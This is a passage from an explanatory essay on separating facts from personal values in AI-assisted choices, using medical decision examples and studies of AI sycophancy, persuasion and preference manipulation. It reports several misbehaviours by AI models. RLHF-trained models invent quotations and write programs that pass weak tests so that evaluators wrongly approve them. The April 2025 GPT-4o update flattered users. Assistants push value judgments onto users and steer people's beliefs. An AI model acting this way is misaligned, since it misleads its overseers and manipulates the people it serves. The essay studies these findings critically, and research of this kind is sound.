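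Deliberation is meant to provide that time. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose, report how confident they are, or compare answers in tournaments that expose contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This should help when a rater has overlooked a fact. On matters of taste, deliberation may create a preference instead of revealing one, or distort it, as writing down reasons seemed to do in Wilson's puzzle experiment. Whoever proposes the criteria also gains influence over the choices. A developer could test for this by giving two groups differently worded criteria and checking whether they make the same choices.

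## Choosing a medical treatment: facts from AI, priorities from the patient

When a rater picks one of two answers, her choice mixes what she believes with what she likes. Decision theory has a standard way of keeping the two apart, and medical researchers use it to compare treatments. They list the possible outcomes of each treatment, multiply the probability of each outcome by its value to the patient, and add the results:

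expected value of a treatment = sum over all outcomes of (probability × value to the patient)

An AI that has read more trials than any doctor may know the probabilities best, because they are facts about the illness and the treatment, but the values come from the patient. An AI could therefore know far more medicine than Ruth and still be unable to work out which treatment suits her until it learned what she cares about.

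### How the same facts support opposite choices

Suppose Ruth has a serious illness and can choose between two treatments. With treatment A, 90% of patients survive, but 40% of the survivors have a lasting side effect. With treatment B, 80% survive and 10% of the survivors have the side effect. Out of 100 patients, this gives:

| | Healthy survivors | Survivors with the side effect | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
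| Treatment A | 54 | 36 | 10 |
| Treatment B | 72 | 8 | 20 |

Let death have a value of 0, healthy survival a value of 1, and survival with the side effect a value of *s*. To find *s*, a doctor could ask Ruth to imagine that she already has the side effect and that an operation would either cure her or kill her. If she would be indifferent about having the operation at a 70% chance of success, her *s* is 0.7.

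Treatment A is then worth 0.54 + 0.36*s*, and treatment B is worth 0.72 + 0.08*s*. A is better if 0.28*s* is more than 0.18, or *s* is above about 0.64. For a patient with an *s* of 0.8, A is worth 0.83 and B 0.78. For a patient with an *s* of 0.5, A is worth 0.72 and B 0.76. The two patients can therefore both be right to choose different treatments, even if they agree on every probability.

New facts change the threshold. If a larger trial showed that A causes the side effect in only 30% of survivors, A would be better for anyone whose *s* is above about 0.47. The patient at 0.5 should then switch from B to A, even though her priorities have not changed. An AI could correct her choice by telling her about the trial.

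*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between predicting an outcome and deciding what to do about it. It proposes that doctors ask patients directly about their priorities, rather than let a system infer them, whenever the patient can take part. The proposal draws on 21 sources, and nobody has yet tested it in a clinic. One of those sources, a review of 67 studies, found that most AI tools in this area predicted patients' preferences and few helped patients work them out.

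Di Palma and colleagues also point out that a prediction can concern the wrong outcome or the wrong period. A model might forecast survival after one year when Ruth cares about whether she can look after her son for the next ten years. The probabilities are facts, but the choice of which ones to calculate depends on what matters to her.

### Imagining an illness and living with it

The value *s* also depends partly on a prediction, not only on Ruth's priorities. She has never had the side effect, so when she puts *s* at 0.5, she is partly guessing what life with it would be like. Suppose she would put *s* at 0.8 after living with the side effect for two years. By that later value, choosing B makes her worse off by 0.044, which is as bad as replacing a 4.4% chance of healthy survival with death. An AI may be better than she is at predicting how she would find life with the side effect.

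Psychologists call predictions of one's own feelings affective forecasts. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues compared 49 dialysis patients, whose blood a machine had to filter three times a week, with 49 healthy people of similar age and background. For a week, everyone rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant) when a handheld computer beeped at random times. The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the healthy people predicted that they would average −0.38 if they were on dialysis.

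The patients made a similar mistake in reverse. They thought they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above what the healthy people reported. They had adapted to dialysis but didn't seem to realize how much.

Patients may mean something different by "very pleasant" than healthy people do. Riis and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap, because earlier studies found similar gaps on scales with more clearly defined points. A weekly average can also hide bad hours. In *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue* (2025), a study of 156 dialysis patients, many reported more fatigue and worse mood after their sessions.

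*Decision-making strategies* (Desmond, Brubaker and Ellner, 2013) reports the gap on the same scale as *s*. Healthy people put life on dialysis at 0.39, while patients put it at 0.56. For life with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag, the figures were 0.80 and 0.92. Neither error would change the choice between A and B. If the side effect were as bad as dialysis, B would be better on both figures, and if it were like a colostomy, A would be. Forecasting errors matter most when the choice is close. With the larger trial's threshold of 0.47, for example, a healthy person's estimate for dialysis would favor B and a patient's would favor A.

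The size of the gap between patients' and the public's valuations is uncertain. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* describes one meta-analysis that found no significant difference and a later, larger one that did.

### Errors in the other direction

People can overestimate as well as underestimate how well they will adapt. Halpern and Arnold (2008) raised the problem of such errors in serious medical decisions in *Affective Forecasting*, but they knew of no direct research on how accurately patients foresee their own well-being. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *After Adversity Strikes*, then followed people who had just lost a limb. A few weeks after surgery, they rated their well-being at 56.2 on average and expected it to reach 63.4 within three months, but the later average was 56.1. A second group, patients with new colostomies, expected a rise of about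 ten points in the first month and reported a rise of about four. Looking back, they remembered a rise of about nine.

Peeters and colleagues suggest that the amputees may have mostly adapted before the first survey and expected to keep improving. Both samples were small, and the comparison of well-being included only 32 amputees. *Divergent directions of bias* (2026) describes how patients choosing a form of dialysis can also be too optimistic, because they focus on how well it works and underestimate the burden of repeating it for years. An AI that always told patients they would feel better than they expected would mislead these patients.

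Psychologists also disagree about how bad people are at predicting their own feelings, which is called affective forecasting. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, asked students before the 2008 American presidential election how they would feel after it. Students accurately predicted how happy they would be about the result. They overestimated its effect only when they predicted their general happiness and later reported it without the election being mentioned. Most people asked the general question thought it meant how they would feel when thinking about the event, and a clearer question reduced the error.

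Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* that this analysis had left out many studies that contradicted it and misclassified others. Levine's group answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same after they made the recommended changes.

Both sides of this dispute lead to similar advice for Ruth. She needs to predict what her life as a whole will be like, including the hours when she isn't thinking about the side effect. Asking her about an ordinary Tuesday two years from now may remove part of the error if Levine's group is right. If Wilson and Gilbert are right, more of it will remain, and she will need evidence from people who have lived with the side effect.

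An AI could supply that evidence without being good at imagining feelings. The models in *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), which included GPT-4o, got at least one basic emotion wrong in nearly 65% of cases when predicting how people had felt about experiences those people described. Those models are now old, and they improved when the researchers showed them similar examples. But a system that only reported the dialysis patients' average mood to healthy people would have given them a figure more than a point above their own forecast, on a scale four points long. It would be harder to tell whether the average applied to any one of them.

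### Which self should set the value

If Ruth would put *s* at 0.5 now and at 0.8 later, the 0.5 is a mistake only if the difference comes from a bad forecast. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* lists several things that happen as people adapt. They learn new skills, take up activities that their condition allows, lower their expectations, and sometimes change their view of what matters in life. Someone who learns to walk with a stick has found out that the condition is less limiting than she feared, while someone who stops caring about walking has acquired a different preference.

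Researchers disagree about whether such changes are improvements. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of the arguments over whose valuations to use, quotes one view that disabled people may reach a more insightful idea of health, and another that they tie their happiness to what they have come to see as achievable. An AI might correctly predict that Ruth will adapt but be unable to determine which description fits her.

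In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) found that people's experience of both illness and health did not settle how good life with an illness is. They surveyed 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public. They asked people how much of their lifespan they would give up to live in full health. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about as low as people who had never had one. Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients relied on a theory of how the colostomy had affected them instead of remembering it accurately.

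How much of *s* an AI could forecast also depends on what *s* measures. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* argues that happiness can measure the subjective value of an experience. On that view, a good forecast of Ruth's happiness would give her most of what she needs to know. But Riis and colleagues note that people also value meaning, achievement and identity, which may have little to do with mood. If Ruth were a violinist and the side effect were numb fingers, she might accept that she would be cheerful again within two years and still put a low value on a life in which she couldn't play.

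Ruth can therefore have good reason to defer to an AI's predictions of how she will feel, and even of how she will later rank her options. But her present attitude still determines what she wants now, and how much weight to give her future attitudes is a separate value judgment that a forecast cannot settle for her.

### Words that hide a value

Doctors and AI systems often use terms that mix facts with values. "Severe fatigue" may mean that a patient sleeps 14 hours a day and can't climb the stairs, which someone could check. It also implies that this is very bad, and a patient who works from her bed might disagree.

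*Adaptation and illness severity* describes how people can change their attitude to a condition, or how they handle it, while the condition stays the same. If patients' own ratings define severity, an illness becomes less severe as they adapt, even if they still can't climb the stairs. Physical limits could define severity instead, but then it would no longer measure how bad the illness is for them. *It must be awful for them* adds that people rating a health condition also have to interpret the scale, and that their own health affects how sharply they distinguish mild states from serious ones.

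"Acceptable risk" works in the same way. Treatment A's 10% risk of death is a fact, but whether that risk is acceptable depends on what Ruth would gain from the treatment and what she would face otherwise. Suppose an assistant advises her that A has "an unacceptable risk of severe side effects". Ruth may take this for a summary of the evidence, which is only that 40% of survivors have the side effect. To prefer B on those figures, the assistant must also have assumed that *s* is below 0.64. Ruth can't correct that assumption if she doesn't know about it, but she could easily disagree with a stated value of *s*.

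### What language models do with a patient's stated values

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether AI advice changes when the patient's values do. He took two cases from the records of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. One patient had cancer and was on chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case had 13 versions. One included no patient preferences, and the other 12 each added a statement, such as that quality of life mattered more to the patient than length of life, or that the patient would take higher risks for a chance of a better outcome.

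Four models gave advice on every version, for a total of 104 trials. Each model also rated its recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

| Model | Score when the patient stated no preference | Average shift after a statement | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 |
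| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 |

The average shifts were 13% to 27% of the scale's four-point range. Yet in every trial with a stated preference, the models reported that they had acknowledged the patient's values. A sentence in the advice about respecting the patient's wishes is therefore poor evidence that those wishes affected the advice.

The small shifts are hard to interpret. The average includes four statements, out of 12, about matters such as how many options the patient wanted to hear about, which Basu didn't expect to make the advice more or less aggressive. Statements about risk moved the scores by about 1.2 points. Also, a model that starts at 2.0 can become only one point more conservative. Most importantly, advice shouldn't always change when values do. In the choice between A and B, a patient whose *s* is 0.7 and one whose *s* is 0.95 should get the same recommendation.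 Without knowing where the threshold lay in the two cases, nobody can say how large the shift should have been.

The default scores may matter more. GPT-5.2 rated its advice at 4.0 in the heart case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs at 2.0. When a patient such as Ruth doesn't supply a value for *s*, the model in effect supplies one. If the scores reflect real differences in treatment, the advice she gets will depend on which assistant the clinic bought.

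Basu also tried six changes to the instructions for GPT-5.2, using only the heart case. Two helped a little, raising the expected shifts from four of eight to five of eight, which could easily be chance. One had the model score each option against several criteria, and the other had it disclose its own default leaning. Having the model list the patient's values before answering made its advice slightly less responsive to them.

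The study is a pilot because it used two cases, one run per version and scores that the models gave themselves. Stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested. A more decisive test would have doctors score the answers and use choices like the one between A and B, where one can calculate the value of *s* at which the advice should switch.

### Correctness and taste in a rating of "helpful"

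"Helpful" is another word that combines a fact with a value. Suppose a rater compares two chatbot answers, a warm one and a brisk one. A correct answer is worth 3 points to her and a warm tone 1 point. If she thinks both answers are equally likely to be correct, she picks the warm one. Now a fact-checker finds that the warm answer has only a 20% chance of being correct, while the brisk one has a 90% chance. By her own priorities, the warm answer is worth

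0.2 × 3 + 1 = 1.6

and the brisk answer is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Her taste for warmth was not a mistake, but her click was.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed what can happen when developers train a model on such judgments. They took two small models, one that answered questions about long texts and one that wrote programs, and trained them with rewards that imitated human approval. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, like those people tended to write when checking code.

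Paid evaluators then judged whether the answers were correct. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and earned more if they were right. After the training, they approved of more answers, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The evaluators had become worse at spotting the wrong ones:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers judged correct before training | After training |
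|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort. But the trained models invented quotations and statistics to support wrong answers, and argued for those answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

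The evaluators in this experiment judged only correctness, not what they liked. The results therefore show people failing to judge facts but are not evidence against people's authority over their own preferences. The training made people worse at judging correctness because it rewarded whatever looked right to them.

The models of 2024 were much weaker than current ones, and the evaluators had tight time limits. More recent evidence, such as the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, also shows that ordinary raters judge accuracy poorly, but it doesn't show whether current models learn to mislead raters as much.

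Asking a model whether it is sure is a poor way to check its answer. Di Palma and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tested ten language models on medical cases and asked "Are you sure?" without adding any information. The models changed more correct diagnoses to incorrect ones than the reverse. Di Palma and colleagues conclude that doctors should check an answer against outside evidence, and the same applies to a developer who collects ratings.

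### Asking for the two parts separately

A developer could use one system to write the answers and another to check their factual claims against sources, with people verifying a sample of the checks. Raters would then choose between the two corrected answers. Since both would be accurate, the choice would mostly reflect tone, length and emphasis. The developer could train one model on the fact-checks and another on these choices. Wen and colleagues suggest studying whether more detailed feedback is harder to game than a single verdict, but they didn't test this.

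Facts and style can never be completely separated. Correcting an error may change an answer's style by making it longer or more hesitant. Whether an explanation is clear depends on who reads it. A developer could check for such problems by changing only the facts in an answer and seeing whether raters' opinions of its tone also change.

Someone also has to decide how much correctness is worth compared with warmth. If a correct answer were worth only 1 point to the rater in the example, the warm answer would be worth 1.2 and the brisk one 0.9, so she would be right to choose the warm one even after the fact-check. A person might have such priorities when reading horoscopes for fun but would not when asking about a drug dose. A developer who sets one trade-off for everyone makes a value judgment on users' behalf, much as a clinical model does when it fills in *s* for a patient who hasn't given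 one. So developers need to ask raters, or preferably users, separately what they would give up for accuracy in a particular setting.

A doctor can break *s* into parts in a similar way. *Are preferences over health states informed?* compares what the public expects from poor health with what patients report on five points: activities, enjoyment, independence, relationships and avoiding being a burden. If Ruth predicted how the side effect would affect her on each point, her doctor or an AI could show her where people who have had it report something different. Those people should include current and former patients, both those who adapted well and those who adapted badly.

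The doctor would then ask for *s* again. If Ruth now says 0.8, her earlier answer was probably uninformed, and A is the better treatment for her. If she accepts the forecast and still says 0.5, the doctor has no factual error left to correct, and B is the better treatment for her, even if most patients would choose A.

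## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 and preferences that AI can shift

Once Ruth's doctor has corrected her forecast, whatever priorities she still has are her own. An AI assistant she talks to every day could change those priorities too. If its developer trains it on her approval, the training rewards any change that makes her easier to please. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. It withdrew the update within days.

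### How the update passed its tests

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of OpenAI's two accounts of the update, explains that the company trains models on several reward signals at once. Some score whether answers are correct or safe, and others whether users like them. The April update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily).

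Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer's total is 8 − 3*w* and the flattering answer's is 6 + 3*w*. Training favors the honest answer when *w* is below one-third and the flattering answer when *w* is above one-third, even if the developer never wanted a flattering model.

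OpenAI's automated tests of the new model's behavior generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried it by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured it. The company followed the users' ratings over its testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

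OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides praising users, the new model fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

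Suppose Ruth has quarreled with her sister and asks ChatGPT whether she was unfair. It tells her that she did nothing wrong, and she clicks thumbs-up. A week later the sisters still aren't speaking, and Ruth wishes ChatGPT had told her to apologize. Her click was good evidence that she liked the answer when she read it, but OpenAI mistakenly treated many such clicks as evidence that the answers were good for the people who got them.

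Neither account gives figures for how many users approved at first or objected later. The people who complained may not have been the ones who clicked thumbs-up, so the episode doesn't show that individual users changed their minds.

### Experiments with flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattering advice affects people. They first found that 11 AI models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them 51% of the time.

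Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with a flattering or a critical model. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the differences between the flattering and critical versions.

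| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to consult it again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't significantly weaken its effect on their judgment.

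The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore be due to criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. It is also unclear how far flattery changed what people valued. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants may have felt more in the right because they were thinking about fewer of the relevant facts.

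Cheng and colleagues observe that this kind of sycophancy is hard to check against an external ground truth. If an assistant tells Ruth that Nice is the capital of France, a developer can look up the answer, but no reference work records whether she was unfair to her sister. Her approval is much easier to collect, and the flattering model gets more of it.

### Users who hand over value judgments

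Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in ordinary use. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from a week in December 2025. They counted conversations that could lead users to believe falsehoods, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. Users handed over value judgments to a severe degree in less than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

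In one group of severe cases, users asked whether a partner was manipulating them or whether they had behaved correctly. Claude called partners "toxic" or told users to leave, without helping users work out what they wanted from the relationship. Users had nearly always asked for these judgments and rarely disputed them.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. But when there were signs that users had actually adopted a value judgment or taken an action that conflicted with their own values, they gave a thumbs-up far less often than average. For example, some had sent romantic messages that Claude drafted, and came back to say "it wasn't me". Users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs gave a thumbs-up more often than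 average, and most of them still held those beliefs.

The low ratings are weaker evidence of reflection than they seem, because the researchers often identified harmful actions and value judgments by the regret users expressed, and people who regret a conversation will probably rate it badly. The researchers would have missed users who regretted following Claude's advice but never told Claude. The high ratings are ambiguous too, because some people may want to defer. If Ruth asks for a moral verdict because she trusts the adviser, she is exercising her right to decide by choosing to let the adviser answer.

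A separate test suggests that raw approval pushes an AI toward these answers more strongly than a well-designed reward model does. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial requests with AI help and generated up to 32 answers to each. They then used a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among the answers. Choosing from more answers didn't noticeably change the share that made the judgment for the user, so the reward model neither favored such answers nor reliably discouraged them.

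### Moral dilemmas and petitions

An AI can also influence moral judgments that nobody asked it to make. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. For 12 of them, some participants first heard six people on a video call, actors following a script, give answers that went against common moral norms. Others heard the same answers from what they believed was an AI but was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice. The recorded answers came either without explanation or with a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

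When the supposed AI gave reasons, participants conformed to it about as much as they did to the actors. On the researchers' index, where a lower number means more conformity, the averages were 1.23 for the AI with reasons, 1.12 for the actors and 1.56 for the AI without reasons. Participants gave each answer aloud and then recorded an answer on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56% of the private answers differed from the spoken ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons.

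Venerina and colleagues infer that the actors changed what people were willing to say in front of others, while the AI's reasons changed what people thought. This is plausible, but participants filled in the form during the same session, so the study can't show whether their new opinions lasted. Some participants also felt that little outside influence had shaped their answers. One called the AI's reasons a hint but still felt the decision was entirely their own, much as people in choice-blindness experiments defend a choice they never made.

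A much larger study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), recruited 14,779 British adults. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro spent about seven minutes urging participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. Signing required a name and an email address. People urged to sign were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. However, participants were paid to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort.

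The AI also made people's opinions of the petitions more favorable, but the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was one of the best ways to change their opinions. But it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The AI increased signing mainly among people who had already supported the cause, and it changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't.

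A developer who used signatures to measure what people want could therefore conclude that a cause was more popular when the AI was just better at getting people to sign. But the conversation may only have prompted someone who already opposed nuclear weapons to do what she would have endorsed anyway. A large change in behavior doesn't by itself mean the AI changed anyone's values.

### When changing the answer counts as success

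The off-switch game fixed Ruth's preferences before play began, so the assistant could only learn them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the assistant change them as well. In their model, a person's state of mind, written θ, determines how much reward she assigns to each of the AI's actions. An action can affect both the world and θ. An AI that aims for a high reward from her can get it by producing an outcome she likes or by changing θ so that she likes the outcome it produces.

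Their example is Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. Showing them to him is worth −100 by his present preferences, but it turns him into a believer, and to a believer it is worth +100. Let doing nothing be worth 0. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories twice, its score depends on which of Bob's preferences serve as the standard:

| Standard | First time | Second time | Total |
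|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −100 | −100 | −200 |
| Bob's final preferences | +100 | +100 | +200 |
| Bob's preferences just before each showing | −100 | +100 | 0 |

Doing nothing scores 0 by all three standards. An AI that goes by Bob's final preferences will therefore convert him, while one that goes by his initial preferences will leave him alone. For an AI that adds up the rewards he gives along the way, the two options are tied after two steps, but converting him scores 100 higher after a third showing.

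Judging by final preferences gives the AI credit for any change that ends in approval. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Users also click thumbs-up after reading an answer. If ChatGPT has just convinced Ruth that she treated her sister fairly, she already believes this when she rates the answer.

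Serving Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts out skeptical of conspiracy theories. If he already believes in them when the AI learns what he wants, it will keep showing them to him, and if he loses interest, it will try to win him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Serving a person's initial preferences can also make him miserable. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would still make him a poet and keep him one.

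Adding up the rewards along the way lets an AI offset Bob's early objections with later approval that it created. Carroll and colleagues propose a version of a more cautious rule, which allows only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, this rule permits nothing. It could also block a tutor or therapist whose help some possible version of the person would reject.

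The numbers can't show whether an influence is bad. Suppose a man hates running and asks his assistant not to suggest it. The assistant persuades him to go anyway, and he comes to love it and wants to run every day. If the first run is worth −100 to him and later ones +100, his case has the same totals as Bob's, yet many people would be glad to have such an assistant. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story can reverse people's intuitions even when the mathematics stays the same.

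After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage influence that people come to resent. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, users enjoy clickbait at first but then lose trust in the service, so a system that plans far enough ahead will avoid it. Flattery that becomes tiresome would score poorly for the same reason. But a longer horizon also gives an AI more time to benefit from changing people, as in Bob's case, where the benefit of converting him doesn't come until the third step.

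### Whether people's later verdict settles the matter

Someone who holds that people are the ground truth about their own wants could cite the April episode as support. On this view, the clicks were only a first reaction. People rejected the model after a few days, OpenAI accepted their judgment, and humans still determined what counted as failure.

This reply is partly right. People could see what was wrong with the update without a standard independent of all human attitudes, and a perfect predictor of users' considered opinions might have warned OpenAI before the release. But users weren't the only ones who later judged the update to be bad. After looking at internal signals as well as user feedback, OpenAI wrote that the model's behavior wasn't meeting the company's expectations. Its written guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and some of its testers had been uneasy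 before most users saw the update. The decision was partly the designers' judgment of what was good for users.

Asking people for a later verdict also works only if they can recognize what has happened to them. The flattery in April was obvious. Some of the Claude users who sent messages they hadn't written also noticed that something was wrong, but most of the users who had come to believe in conspiracies did not. If Anthropic had asked these believers for their considered opinion, many would presumably have thanked Claude, as some did in their conversations with it.

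Waiting helps when an influence wears off. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of at most ten minutes with a language model temporarily shifted people's reported priorities toward personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with seeing AI material without interacting. If Ruth had such a conversation and then felt like turning down a request from her sister, she could wait until the effect had passed before answering. If she answered straight away, she might do harm before her priorities returned to normal.

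Other effects last longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) contacted some participants again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original change in political opinion remained. If someone had then asked these participants whether the AI had persuaded them fairly, the answers would have come from people whose opinions it had already changed.

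Using AI may also change how much people want to use it. In the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time, even if they hadn't chosen the AI the first time. They made this choice immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief. If it lasts, a company that measures long-term satisfaction will partly be measuring a preference that its product created.

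Bob the believer really wants more conspiracy theories, and he has constitutive authority about what he wants now. But that doesn't settle whether the AI should have made him a believer. Before the change, Bob would have said no, and his present authority doesn't extend to what he wanted then.

### Telling persuasion from manipulation

If a person's later approval may result from the influence, a developer needs evidence about how the influence worked. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from them. If an assistant recommends a hotel to Ruth because the hotel pays the assistant's developer, and doesn't tell her about the payment, it is manipulating her even if she loves her stay. A campaign's chatbot is instead trying to persuade her if it discloses that its goal is to get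 her signature and gives her accurate reasons to sign.

The April update is harder to classify. GPT-4o flattered users because its training had rewarded approval, not because anyone had given it a secret plan to keep Ruth from apologizing to her sister. Users who didn't know about that reward couldn't allow for it, so part of what shaped the answers was hidden from them. A test only for deliberate deception would miss this problem.

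*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, measures a model's methods separately from their results. In nine experiments with 10,101 participants, the researchers counted how often a model used manipulative cues and compared changes in people's beliefs or behavior with those in a control group. In one condition the model had a covert goal and instructions to use such cues, and in another it had only the goal. Results alone don't show whether a model used manipulation, because manipulative tactics can fail and honest arguments can change many minds. Neither measurement relies on people saying afterwards that they are happy with the result.

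Developers can also check whether a model persuades people with true statements. In the 2025 political experiments, with 76,977 people, the most persuasive of eight prompts told the model to give people facts and evidence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims, they found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A fact-checker can catch false claims even if the listener already believes them, but selective truths are harder to catch. For example, a reply that leaves out the sister's side of the quarrel can mislead Ruth even if every sentence in it is true.

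Ruth could also set limits in advance, for instance by asking her assistant to push her to exercise but not to try to change her politics. The assistant couldn't have shaped these instructions, because she would give them before it had influenced her. But they would have the same weakness as any initial preference, because she might rule out a good argument she hasn't heard yet.

A developer could instead give a new model to only some users, and later show the same conversations with it to both those users and others who had never talked to it. If the first group approved of the model's answers much more than the second did, the developer would have reason to suspect that using the model had changed their standards. The comparison wouldn't show which group's standards were better. The second group also couldn't say what Ruth wants, because they have only evidential authority about her preferences.

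Carroll and colleagues consider judging every change in a person's preferences by a single privileged set, such as the preferences she would have if she knew more, but someone would have to choose that set. People can disagree about how hard an assistant should push a man to run, even if the assistant is open and truthful with him. His own view should count heavily, but it will depend on whether the assistant asks him before he starts running or after he has run fifty times.

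## Coherent extrapolated volition: following what people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an AI far more capable than people should work out what humanity would want after learning and thinking much more, and then act on the wishes that people would share.

### Fred and the diamond

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is box A, from his "volition", which is box B because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who knows where the diamond is doesn't help Fred by giving him box A, even though he asked for it.

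Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what she would choose if she were changed in certain ways. Yudkowsky asks what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and "had grown up farther together". His example of Fred, who wants a diamond and picks box A when the diamond is in box B, illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster covers plans that a person would improve given another week to think.

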